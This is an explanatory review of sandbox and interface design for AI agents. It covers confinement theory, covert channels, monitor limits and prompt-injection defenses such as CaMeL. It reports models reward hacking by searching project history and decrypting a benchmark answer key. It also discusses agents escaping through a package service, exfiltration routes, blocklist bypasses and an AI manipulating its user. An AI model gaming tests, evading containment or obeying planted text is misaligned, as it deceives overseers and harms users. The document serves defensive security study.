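# Interface and sandbox design for AI agents: containment and testability

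## How an AI agent acts on a computer, and what a sandbox restricts

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Agents write and test software, search the web, fill in forms and operate office programs. The model itself only produces text, so every agent needs software, called the harness, to carry out the actions the model requests. The harness also supplies the model with instructions, tools and memory. The agent's interface consists of the actions available to the model and the form in which it receives their results. The agent usually works inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, programs and networks the code inside it can reach.

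Zhu and Cai's (2026) review of research on agents, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describes an agent system as $S = (M, H, E, U)$, where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which actions take effect, and U the user or institution that delegates authority. They argue that any test result applies to the whole system. A model's capability does not determine its authority, since a strong model may have no authority to act and a weak one may hold broad credentials. The interface and sandbox are part of H and E, so a developer can change both without retraining the model. Such changes affect how much damage the agent can do and what a test of it measures.

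### The agent loop

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) describes the loop behind Codex CLI, the company's coding agent for a user's own machine. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools with their arguments, a note on the current folder, and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model replies either with a message for the user, which ends the turn, or with a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. After running a tool call, the harness appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

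The model never operates the computer itself. *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's documentation for Claude agents that operate a whole desktop, describes the same division of labour. The model outputs a request for, say, a left click at the coordinates (512, 742). The customer's application performs the click in a container or virtual machine, then returns a screenshot if one was requested, or just "OK" for actions with nothing to show.

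Codex resends the entire conversation with each request, so whatever the agent has read stays in its prompt until the harness condenses the history to save space. The text of a web page therefore reaches the model in the same stream as the user's instructions. This makes prompt injection possible, where an attacker plants text in something the agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction. The prompt also describes the sandbox, including which folders the agent may write to, what network access it has and when it should ask permission. This description informs the model but doesn't enforce these limits, so something outside the model has to.

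### One task through four interfaces

Suppose a purchasing clerk asks an agent to copy the price of a valve, €14.20, from a supplier's web page into an order file on the clerk's computer.

The narrowest interface is a fixed set of tools. A common standard for offering them is Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, which gives each tool a unique name and a schema that formally describes the arguments it accepts. The model may discover and call these tools by itself, although the specification advises keeping a human in the loop. Here the clerk's company might offer two tools, one that returns the price for a part number and one that writes a price into a line of the order. The agent sees the two descriptions, sends a part number to the first tool, receives "14.20" and sends that price to the second tool with a line number. It cannot open another page, delete the file or start a program, because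 no tool does these things. It also cannot notice what the first tool leaves out. If the page quotes the price for a pack of ten and the tool returns only the number, the order will be wrong even though every call is valid. Zhu and Cai count this among the limits of typed tools, since the arguments can still be wrong after a service has checked the caller, the arguments and the log.

A command-line interface, or shell, is formally one more tool. In Codex it takes a command, a working folder and a time limit, but the command can run any program on the machine. The agent can download the page, search its source code for the price, rewrite the line in the order file and print the line to check it. The information it misses is mostly visual. The downloaded source won't include a price that the site's scripts insert after loading, or show a price inside a picture as text. An agent that can write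 and run programs may get round both problems. Because a shell allows so much, nearly all the restraint has to come from the sandbox.

A browser interface shows the page after its scripts have run. Playwright, a browser-automation tool that agents can use through MCP, gives the agent a text outline of the page, called the accessibility tree, with a short reference for each element. In an example from Playwright's documentation, a button has the label "Submit" and the reference e12, and the agent clicks it by naming e12. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* combines this outline with screenshots and offers 27 tools by default. The agent can now read the price as a visitor would, but it cannot edit the order file on the clerk's disk unless the harness adds a file tool or the order form is itself a web page. The agent may also have more access to the web than the task needs, because Playwright keeps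 logins and cookies between sessions by default. An agent sent to read a price may therefore be logged in to an account from which it can place orders.

The full desktop is the most general of the four. The agent sees a screenshot and acts by mouse and keyboard. It finds the price in a browser window, opens the spreadsheet, clicks a cell, types 14.20 and takes another screenshot. It can do almost anything a person could do at that computer, including work in old programs that offer no tools. But what a click does depends on window layout, timing and which field is active. Typed text goes wherever the last successful click put the cursor, so Anthropic tells developers to stop a series of actions at the first failure. A log of coordinates is also harder to check against a rule than a log of named calls.

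Controlled experiments show that the choice of interface affects how often the same model succeeds. However, agents rarely have just one interface. Anthropic's introductory example for desktop control adds a shell and a text editor, and an agent with all three can reach everything that the broadest of them can. Zhu and Cai recommend typed tools where they suffice and graphical control as a fallback, with one policy covering both; otherwise the agent could use the fallback to bypass restrictions on the typed tools.

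### What the sandbox restricts

An interface limits what the agent can ask for, while a sandbox limits what the resulting code can reach. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers on this layer, lists the resources to protect as files, processes, the network and any credentials within reach. How long the code's changes last also matters.

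A sandbox might let the agent write to the clerk's order folder and hide the rest of the disk. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, offers three levels of folder access: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. Process limits determine which other programs the agent's code can see or interfere with, and how much memory and computing time it can use. Egress control limits where the sandbox can send data over the network, usually through an allowlist, which blocks every destination not on it. In the clerk's case, the allowlist could contain only the supplier's site.

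Credentials are safest when they never enter the sandbox, because a key that is not there cannot leak from it, whoever is at fault. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, reports that Cowork leaves credentials in the password store of the user's operating system, outside the virtual machine.

The chat product claude.ai gives each session a temporary file system, whereas a coding agent works in a project folder that outlives the session. *Choose a sandbox environment*, an Anthropic guide for users of its coding agent Claude Code, warns that a session with write access to configuration files can leave settings that run outside the sandbox at the next launch. The guide also notes that isolation does not stop the files an agent reads from being sent to the company that runs the model.

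Sandboxes also differ in how much they share with the host, the machine they run on. The main difference is whether they share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices for every program.

| Type of isolation | Kernel that the agent's code uses | What separates it from the host |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | The host's | Rules on which files and networks a process may use |
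| Container | The host's | A separate view of files, processes and networks |
| Container with gVisor | A substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program | The substitute handles requests that would otherwise reach the host's kernel |
| MicroVM | Its own, in a small and fast virtual machine | Simulated hardware |
| Full virtual machine (VM) | Its own, with a complete operating system | Simulated hardware |

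An ordinary container is exposed to flaws in the kernel it shares with the host and in the software that starts it. Rashidi cites a 2024 flaw, since fixed, in runc, a program that many agent sandboxes depend on. The flaw let a specially made container reach the host's files. gVisor's substitute kernel leaves less of the host's kernel exposed, with modest overhead. According to Ray, a distributed computing project that builds its sandboxes on gVisor, a sandbox starts in tens of milliseconds and hundreds fit on a machine, whereas virtual machines have to boot their own kernels. Anthropic considers a dedicated VM the strongest separation, but a VM does not restrict access it has been set up to allow. A VM with a writable order folder and open internet access protects the clerk's other files, but the agent can still change the order file or send its contents elsewhere.

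### Where the loop runs

A sandbox can enclose the whole agent or only the commands it issues. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, takes the second approach in Inspect, its open-source framework for testing models. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (August 2025) describes a setup in which the model and Inspect both stay outside the sandbox, and Inspect sends commands into it.

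When the model requests a shell command, the shell tool's code runs in Inspect's own process on the evaluator's side, passes the command into the sandbox, collects the output and returns it to the model. Only the work that tools, agents and scoring programs explicitly send to the sandbox runs there. AISI's *Sandboxing*, the manual for this part of Inspect, stresses that setting up a sandbox does not move the tools, agents or scoring programs themselves into it.

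The security argument is that the agent's code starts out with no access to the program that runs and grades the test. AISI adds that Inspect initiates everything that happens inside the sandbox. This is true of each command, but it is less reassuring than it sounds because one command can start a script that does much more. AISI also acknowledges that an agent might one day attack Inspect's code from within the sandbox.

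Inspect's automatic settings for Docker, the standard container software, cut the container off from the network, but they don't affect Inspect's web search tool, which runs outside the container. If an evaluator supplies a settings file, even just to raise a memory limit, it replaces all the automatic settings. Unless the new file also blocks the network, Docker's default applies, which allows outbound internet access. Inspect is stricter about files. It blocks write access to the host's folders by default, because an agent that could change an evaluation's settings could give later runs more privileges.

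Cowork's first version ran the loop inside the VM along with everything else, and no process outside had the authority to grant the agent an exception. But whenever the VM failed to start, the product was useless. Anthropic then moved the loop out of the VM and kept code execution inside, a change it judges had minimal effect on security. According to Anthropic's support pages, the loop on the user's device now reads and writes files in connected folders and fetches web pages outside the VM, and permission checks in the application govern these actions instead.

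The coding agent Codex applies its sandbox to its own shell tool, and MCP servers, the programs behind MCP tools, have to enforce their own limits. Claude Code's built-in sandbox also covers only shell commands, although users can put the whole agent in a container or VM. With a shell-only sandbox, the clerk's shell could be confined to one folder while an MCP tool ran with the clerk's full access.

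### Who causes the harm, and how much

Anthropic sorts the risks by source. A user may direct the agent to do harm, either maliciously or carelessly, for instance by ordering a destructive command without understanding it. The model may take a harmful action that nobody requested. An outside attacker may target the agent through prompt injection or a conventional attack on the software around it.

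One form of model misbehaviour is reward hacking, in which an agent gets a task marked as solved in a way its designers did not intend. Anthropic reports that its models have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and have recognised a benchmark and decrypted its answer key. In the company's experience, more capable models make fewer ordinary mistakes but are better at finding methods that nobody thought to forbid.

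The sandbox matters in all of these cases because it restricts the agent's actions whatever their cause. Training and filters make a harmful action less likely, while a sandbox limits the blast radius, the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. The clerk's agent can put wrong prices into an order with the two fixed tools, but with an unrestricted shell it can damage every file the clerk can change and send away every file the clerk can read. The execution layer can refuse only actions that its rules forbid. Rashidi's claim that an attacker who has manipulated the model gains nothing if this layer refuses the action therefore doesn't cover a planted instruction to enter €142.00 instead of €14.20, which requires nothing beyond what the clerk has already allowed.

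### Testability

Testability is how well a set-up lets evaluators measure what an agent can do and would do. It has four parts: validity, realism, repeatability and visibility.

A test is valid if its score reflects the ability it is meant to measure. If an agent fails the price task because it misread a blurred digit in a screenshot, its score is weak evidence of how well it understands purchasing. The sandbox can also distort scores. When a command produces more than 10 megabytes of output, Inspect's built-in sandboxes drop the beginning without reporting an error, so the agent may miss a line it needed. A test is realistic to the extent that it resembles the conditions of actual use. To be repeatable, it must start from the same state each time. Inspect gives every test item a fresh sandbox, but its default software image can change when the publisher updates it, so evaluators who want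 the same image next year have to specify a fixed version themselves.

Visibility means that evaluators can see what the agent did, and isolation can reduce it. Companies that tried Cowork found that their security software could not see inside the VM, because the isolation that contained the agent also blocked monitoring. Anthropic's remedy is event logs that administrators retrieve afterwards, but these do not provide live monitoring.

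Testing and containment conflict most over how realistic the environment should be. Evaluators could run the price task on the supplier's live site with the clerk's real account. They would see how the agent copes with changed layouts, expired logins and perhaps hostile text, but a mistake could place a real order. On a private copy of the site, mistakes do no harm, and evaluators can reset everything between runs. But the copy leaves out the other people an action affects and the conditions that change over time, so Zhu and Cai warn against assuming that success on such replicas will carry over to live accounts.

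Narrow sandboxes limit what evaluators can learn in another way. AISI built its toolkit because existing ones might run Python code safely without giving the agent access to the internet or the file system, and evaluators can seldom predict which tools a long task will require. The problem gets harder as the ability being tested gets more dangerous. To test whether an agent can break into computers, evaluators have to give it target computers and the tools to attack them, and the agents that succeed are the ones most able to escape the sandbox. AISI offers full virtual machines for these evaluations, some of which directly test whether an agent can escape.

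## Theory: what confining a program can and cannot guarantee

The theory behind sandboxes is decades older than AI agents. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on private data. Computer scientists already knew how to stop the service from reading or changing anything the customer had not opened to it. The service could still harm the customer in two ways. It could do its job badly, leaving the wrong output as evidence for a complaint, or it could pass the data to its owner, usually without the customer ever finding out. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. A confined program cannot send information to anyone except its caller.

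Lampson wanted a method that works on any program, including hostile ones. He did not promise that a program that works unconfined will still work when confined. With an AI agent, the role of the service's owner is taken by whoever wants the data, such as an attacker who has planted instructions in a web page.

### Channels and rules

Lampson sorted the possible leaks into storage, legitimate and covert channels. A storage channel is anything the operating system keeps that the service can write and an outsider can read, such as a file or a message to another process. Some storage is hard to recognise because the service can send data through files without writing to them. Suppose the system refuses to open a file for writing while another program is reading it. The service can hold a file open for reading or close it, and the service's owner can check which by trying to open the same file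 for writing. Each attempt conveys one bit, and two more files serve as signals to synchronise the sender and receiver.

Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce. Lampson's example was the bill, since the service's owner must get a copy. A strict format limits what a bill can carry to a few bits or tens of bits. The purchasing clerk's order is also a legitimate channel, because it has to reach the supplier. A quantity between 1 and 100 can carry at most $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits, but a 200-character delivery note can hold three 256-bit encryption keys in hexadecimal.

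Covert channels are paths that were never meant to carry information. A service can vary how heavily it uses the processor or disk, and another program can measure the slowdown. The signal is noisy, but a suitable code gets the message through as long as the service has some effect on the system. Later writers use "covert channel" more broadly to include hidden storage such as the file trick. According to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, these channels are typically side effects of trusted software that is working properly. Fixing bugs therefore won't remove them.

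Lampson then looked for rules that would close all three. A confined program must have no memory of its own between calls, or it could collect data now and leak it later. A coding agent whose project folder outlives the session fails this requirement unless something else clears or guards the folder. If the program also called no other program, it would be confined, but such total isolation is impractical because even a harmless-looking request to the operating system counts as a call.

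Under his workable rule, transitivity, any program that a confined program calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it. Trusting a program here means believing that it will neither leak the data nor help the confined program leak it. The operating system has to be trusted because nobody can confine it. Agent sandboxes likewise depend on trusting the host's kernel or the software that simulates a virtual machine.

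Lampson proposed masking for legitimate and covert channels, where the caller decides in advance what goes into them. He compared this to a purchase order, where the customer works out the bill from published prices and the vendor can refuse the job. The operating system has to make the program's visible behaviour match what the caller decided, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity. Lampson conceded that no rigorous method is likely to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. His case that confinement is possible assumes that his examples cover the range of possible channels.

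### What a sandbox can reach

Because access is transitive, taking over an approved service gives the agent, or an attacker working through it, that service's connections as well. In the worst case, the sandboxed agent can therefore reach everything on the allowlist plus everything those services can reach if taken over.

Let $A(v)$ be the set of destinations that $v$ can contact. The calculation starts from the allowlist, $R_0 = A(\text{sandbox})$, and repeats one step:

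$$R_{k+1} = R_k \cup \bigcup_{v \in R_k} A(v)$$

$R_k$ contains everything within $k$ successive takeovers. The calculation ends when a step adds nothing new.

Suppose the clerk's company allows the agent's sandbox to contact two internal servers, a price catalogue and a package mirror, which supplies software packages. The catalogue contacts no other system. The mirror contacts the public internet to fetch new packages. It also contacts a log server to record what it did, and the log server contacts the order database.

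| Services taken over | Newly within reach |
|---|---|
| None | Price catalogue, package mirror |
| Package mirror | Public internet, log server |
| Package mirror, then log server | Order database |

The allowlist has two entries and the reach has five, one of which is the whole public internet. If the company loads the packages in advance and cuts the mirror's outgoing connections, the reach shrinks to the two approved servers. Declaring the mirror trusted produces the same short list on paper, but it leaves those connections open and assumes that nobody will misuse them. That assumption proved wrong in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out through a package service.

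The calculation gives an outer limit but no probabilities, so it doesn't show that taking over a well-maintained mirror may be very hard. The limit can also be too small if $A(v)$ covers only network connections, because some services pass data on as part of their normal work. For example, an attacker doesn't have to take over an approved file-sharing site to collect what the agent uploads there. Makers of deployed agents have already encountered exfiltration through an approved domain. The map therefore has to include everyone who can read what a service stores or forwards, as well as the company that runs the model.

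### How much a covert channel can carry

Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 reply to Lampson by Steven Lipner, who concluded that a system can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert ones brings a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty". Lampson had already suggested a less demanding option for customers who can accept some leakage: limiting the channel's capacity rather than closing it.

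Limiting the rate of a leak protects large secrets better than small ones. At 1 bit a second, a 256-bit key would leak in a little over four minutes, while 100 gigabytes of data, or $8 \times 10^{11}$ bits, would take about 25,000 years. A channel a thousand times faster would leak the key in about a quarter of a second but would still need about 25 years for the data.

A capacity limit thus protects bulk data well but barely protects short secrets. It also protects less against an agent than against the programs Lampson had in mind, because a language model can read the 100 gigabytes and send out only a summary of what matters. A 600-character summary, at 8 bits per character, takes 80 minutes to send at 1 bit a second. Short-lived keys help, because if a key expires after an hour, a channel slower than about 0.07 bits a second cannot finish sending it in time. Keeping the key out of the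 sandbox is simpler and works at any channel speed.

### What a monitor can enforce

Most sandboxes monitor a program and block forbidden steps. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which policies such a monitor can enforce. His class of mechanisms includes firewalls and most protections built into operating systems and hardware. They monitor the steps of a single run as it happens and can stop the program before its next step. They have no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances.

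Schneider describes a program by the set $S$ of all its possible runs. A monitor judges runs one at a time, so any policy $P$ that it enforces must come down to a test $\hat{P}$ on single runs:

$$P(S) \iff \hat{P}(\sigma) \text{ for every run } \sigma \in S$$

Because the monitor cannot predict what a program will do next, a policy must meet two further conditions. First, once a run has failed the test, no later step can make it acceptable, because the program might stop before taking that step. Second, every bad run must fail after a finite number of steps, or the monitor would never intervene. Policies that meet all these conditions are safety properties, which require that some specified bad thing never happens. An example is a limit on which files a program may open.

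Schneider's simplest example is a policy that forbids sending any message after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in the first, where it allows everything. When the program reads a file, the monitor switches to the second state, where it terminates the program if the program tries to send a message.

This rule prevents the contents of files from leaking through messages, but it is stricter than a rule that forbids only leaks. Suppose two programs each read a secret bit. One always sends 1, and the other sends the secret. When the secret is 1, the two runs are identical, yet only the second program leaks, because it would have sent 0 if the secret had been 0. Whether a program leaks thus depends on what it would do in other runs, so a monitor that observes only this run must stop both programs or neither. Schneider concludes that no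 monitor can enforce exactly the absence of information flow, and that monitors said to do so actually enforce a stricter policy.

In the clerk's case, the stricter policy would require the agent to look up the valve's price before opening the order file, because fetching a web page sends a request. If the file then listed a second valve, the agent could not look up its price.

Monitors also cannot guarantee that something good will happen. A sandbox can keep the agent from writing outside the order folder, but it cannot make the agent finish the order. Monitors cannot enforce every safety property either. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a set number of seconds. A monitor cannot enforce this rule because stopping the program does not stop the clock. If the rule counts execution steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program.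 *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, builds this distinction into the theory by separating actions that a monitor can block from those it can only observe.

Even a policy of the right kind holds only if the monitor catches every relevant step. The rule against sending fails if the program can send in a way that the monitor's designers did not count as sending, and Schneider warns that some ways may lie deep inside the system. Inspect's web search tool, which a container's network rule does not cover, is one such route. Lists of forbidden commands are especially prone to such gaps. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, an automated test of 1,709 such lists taken from public code, which found that 69.0% to 98.6% of them could be bypassed, depending on the kind of bypass. An allowlist keeps forgotten routes closed, provided all traffic passes through the check.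 The program must also be unable to alter the monitor, since otherwise it could switch off the policy.

Changing what a program sees can enforce policies that watching it cannot. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), consider a folder containing a file whose existence must stay secret. The policy requires an untrusted program to behave exactly as it would if the file were not there. No monitor can enforce this, because it would have to compare the actual run with a hypothetical run without the file. Rewriting the program so that every folder listing omits the file does enforce the policy. This prevents the program from reacting to the file and doesn't change its behavior if it would have ignored the file anyway. By the same reasoning, if a sandbox leaves credentials outside, nobody has to judge whether a particular message reveals them.

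### Whether layers multiply

Developers often address the limits of one mechanism by adding another, such as a permission check in front of a sandbox. In Schneider's model, several monitors running together enforce all of their policies, as long as each monitor works. If each sometimes fails, the benefit of a second layer depends on whether the failures coincide.

Suppose each of two layers fails on 1% of attacks. If the failures are independent, both layers fail together on $0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$ of attacks, or 0.01%. Now suppose a tenth of each layer's failures come from a common cause that defeats both. That cause alone defeats both layers on $0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001$ of attacks, or 0.1%. Each layer's remaining failures, on 0.009 of attacks, coincide by chance on about $0.009^2 = 0.000081$ of attacks. Both layers therefore fail together on about 0.11% of attacks, eleven times the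 rate for independent failures. A third layer exposed to the same cause would lower this rate only to 0.10%, whereas three independent layers would fail together on 0.0001% of attacks.

Over a thousand independent attacks, the probability that at least one gets through is about 10% at the lower rate and 66% at the higher one. Real attackers may do better, since they can reuse a flaw that worked once.

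Common causes of failure are easy to find. Two containers on one machine, for example, share a kernel. In the clerk's company, reaching the order database requires taking over both the mirror and the log server, but one flaw may be enough if they run the same faulty software. The policy can also be the common cause, when the permission check and the sandbox use the same mistaken allowlist. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in his survey relies on the policy author being honest and does not address errors in writing the policy.

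Nobody seems to know how large the common share is in practice. Rashidi's survey includes five papers on isolation and six on access control, and none of them tests its mechanism against one from the other group on a shared benchmark. The figure of one tenth used above is only an illustration. A developer who multiplies two failure rates assumes that the failures are independent, which these papers have not measured.

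### The undecidability argument

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) raise a more sweeping objection to containment in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They use the theory of computation to argue that nobody can fully contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the best human minds. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting on the world whenever there is reason to predict that its program $R$, given the state of the world $D$, will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure, $\text{Harm}(R, D)$, that always decides correctly, in finite time, whether the program will harm humans.

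Alfonseca and colleagues use the halting problem to prove that no procedure can always detect whether a program will harm humans. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program $T$ and input $I$, whether $T$ will eventually stop when run on $I$. Consider a program that first runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation and then carries out an action that harms humans. It causes harm if and only if $T$ stops, so a procedure that could always detect harm could solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligence can simulate any program on any input, and conclude that no single algorithm can solve every case of the containment problem. In the best case, they write, an arbitrarily small but positive error rate will remain.

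*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, accepts the mathematics but disputes its implications. The theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, but developers need to check only the one they have built. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. The researchers add that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. This suggestion suits an agent with a few fixed tools but is of little use for a coding agent with a shell, whose job is to write and run new programs.

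A sandbox can block a forbidden action when a program attempts it, without predicting whether it will, an approach Hamlen and colleagues had formalized fifteen years earlier. Their example is the policy that a program must never write to the boot sector, the part of a disk with the code that starts the computer. Deciding in advance whether an arbitrary program will ever do so is as hard as the halting problem, but a monitor can wait until the program is about to write there and then block the step. Such a monitor also handles the program in the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, provided the harmful action is on the forbidden list. It doesn't have to determine whether program $T$ halts, because it blocks the harmful action whenever it is attempted.

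Both results can be true because the definition of "containable" requires the control strategy to allow everything harmless, and a sandbox doesn't have to. The sandbox blocks the clerk's agent from every site off the allowlist, including thousands that would do no damage. The unavoidable errors can then all be cases of blocking something harmless. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a checker meant to admit only programs that eventually stop. If it admits only those that stop within 100 steps, it rejects every endless program, along with many slower programs that would have stopped.

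This answer works only for harm that designers can express as a forbidden step. A monitor can recognise a write to the boot sector, but "harm a human" does not name an event it can recognise. The sandbox allows the planted price of €142.00 because it is a permitted change to a permitted file. Hamlen and colleagues explain that enforcement can fail because the mechanism lacks the computing power to prevent a violation, or because it cannot observe the events that matter. In the second case, no mechanism that sees the same events can do better. The halting problem is a limit of the first kind, while the wrong price is a problem of observation, which seems more pressing for agents now in use.

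### Usefulness against security

Confinement is hard because people need something from the confined program. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that complete isolation might mean giving up the enormous benefits a superintelligent AI could bring. They credit Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy's 2016 paper on artificial general intelligence, *The AGI Containment Problem*, with setting out the trade-offs of different containment mechanisms. At the extreme, the most secure method makes the AI useless, which defeats the purpose of building it.

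In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examine a design near that extreme, an Oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions. They find that even this narrow system is hard to control.

A confined AI system might still influence the person who reads its answers. Lampson's definition lets a confined program send anything to its caller, because he was concerned only about leaks to others. Alfonseca and colleagues cite an experiment by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as evidence that an AI which only answers open-ended questions could still manipulate people. The clerk therefore belongs on the map of services that the clerk's agent can reach. If the agent can persuade the clerk to run a command or approve a payment, anything the clerk is authorized to do is within its reach, whatever the allowlist contains.

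The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed in 2012 to allow only yes-or-no answers. Each answer then carries a single bit, which leaves little room for persuasion or help. To learn a price between €0 and €999.99, the clerk would need 17 questions, since there are 100,000 possible prices and $2^{17}$ is the first power of two above that. A form that accepts only a price in that range would convey the same 17 bits at once, so for this task the restriction barely reduces the program's usefulness. A coding agent, however, has to hand over whole programs, which would not fit in an output narrow enough to be harmless.

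## Agent designs that guarantee a security property, and what they cost

A sandbox cannot catch the planted price of €142.00. The model may miss it too, even though it has read the supplier's page. The page and the clerk's request share one stream of tokens, the small units of text that a language model processes, and the model cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. ArnoldIT's *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025) quotes the software developer Simon Willison on this point.

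Developers can put markers around outside text, train the model to ignore instructions inside it, or filter out suspicious passages. All three defences depend on learned behaviour, which an attacker can probe for exceptions. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested PIGuard, a filter trained to recognise injections. PIGuard stopped all of a benchmark's fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of attacks succeeded once an automated attacker could reword them and see which versions worked.

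Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents built on today's language models can offer reliable guarantees. They propose assuming that outside text can fool the model, and building the surrounding software so that this text cannot trigger harmful actions.

### Forbidding combinations of access

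The simplest designs limit which capabilities an agent has at the same time. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Theft through prompt injection needs all three, so removing any one prevents it.

The clerk's agent has all three capabilities. It reads a supplier's page, it can open the order file, and it sends a request to someone else's server even when it only fetches a page. An allowlist containing only the supplier's site limits the last capability but doesn't remove it.

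Willison's rule is about theft. It does not cover an agent that reads a planted instruction and deletes a shared folder. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broader. In the wording that Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces, an agent may have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
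- [C] it changes state or communicates externally.

Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse injections. The rule aims to avoid the most serious consequences, so its diagram overstates the protection by labeling every pair "Safe". For example, an agent with only A and C could still send an attacker's spam from its own account.

Both rules exclude much ordinary office work. Meta's example is an email assistant that reads new messages from anyone, searches the inbox for context and sends replies, which requires all three properties. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, such an agent should work under supervision, for instance with a person approving its actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions.

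Splitting the work into two sessions can help. One agent, with no access to company files, looks up the valve's price, and another enters it in the order. But if the second agent reads free text from the first, that text can contain planted instructions, so ordinary software has to check that only a number is passed between them.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to separate outside text from the choice of actions.

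| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results | Tasks where the model must read a result |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email | Tasks where a finding determines the next step |
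| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified | Tasks that compare the wording of several documents |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another, without tools, reads outside text | Change the values that the reading model returns | Tasks where the planner must understand the text |
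| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program, which then runs on the outside text | Change values inside the program | Steps that the program does not provide for |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the step before the deletion | Replies that depend on the user's exact words |

Unlike the other designs, context minimisation guards against the user's own prompt, for example when a customer tries to talk a sales chatbot into a large discount.

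The map-reduce pattern can leave an attacker with little influence over an agent. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still get a malicious file wrongly included, but could have achieved as much by submitting a real invoice.

### CaMeL and one email request

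CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system (Debenedetti et al., 2025), combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns with checks on individual values. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) explains how CaMeL works.

Suppose the clerk asks the agent to send the order file to the address for orders in the supplier's latest email. A planning model receives this request and a description of the tools, but not the email. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, along these lines:

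```
mail    = latest_email(sender="supplier")
address = ask_reader("Find the address for orders", mail, EmailAddress)
order   = read_file("order.xlsx")
send_email(to=address, attachment=order)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and attaches labels that record where the text came from and who may read it. On the second line, it passes the email to a reading model, which has no tools and must return text in the form of an email address. The address inherits the email's labels. The order file's labels might name the company's staff and the supplier's known address as permitted readers.

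Before sending anything, the interpreter calls a policy, a function that takes the requested action, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny". A sensible policy here would allow sending only if every recipient is permitted to read the attachment.

Suppose the email contains a planted instruction to forward the clerk's whole inbox to a stranger. The planning model never reads the instruction, and no line of the program forwards the inbox. The reading model may follow the instruction, but it can return only an address.

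A subtler attack gets the reading model to return the attacker's address. The program then runs exactly as written and would send the order to the attacker, but the policy blocks it because the attacker is not a permitted reader. A sandbox could not tell permitted readers from others. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that once a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can leak data in a plausible-looking message. But the policy also blocks the supplier's real address if it is new and unlisted, and a new address may be why the clerk wanted the agent to look it up.

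CaMeL would not catch the planted €142.00 either. The reading model returns a number in the right form and the program writes it into the order. A policy could block every price that comes from a web page, but then the agent could not do the job.

### The guarantee and its gaps

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the core guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means that the agent's actions stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. Outside text may affect which of the plan's existing branches runs, but it cannot add a new one. Policies then restrict the data that goes into each action.

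The guarantee assumes that the user's request contains no malicious text, so it fails if the user unknowingly pastes some in from a website. It also assumes that the tool descriptions can be trusted. Data is protected only if developers write correct policies and the interpreter labels every value correctly.

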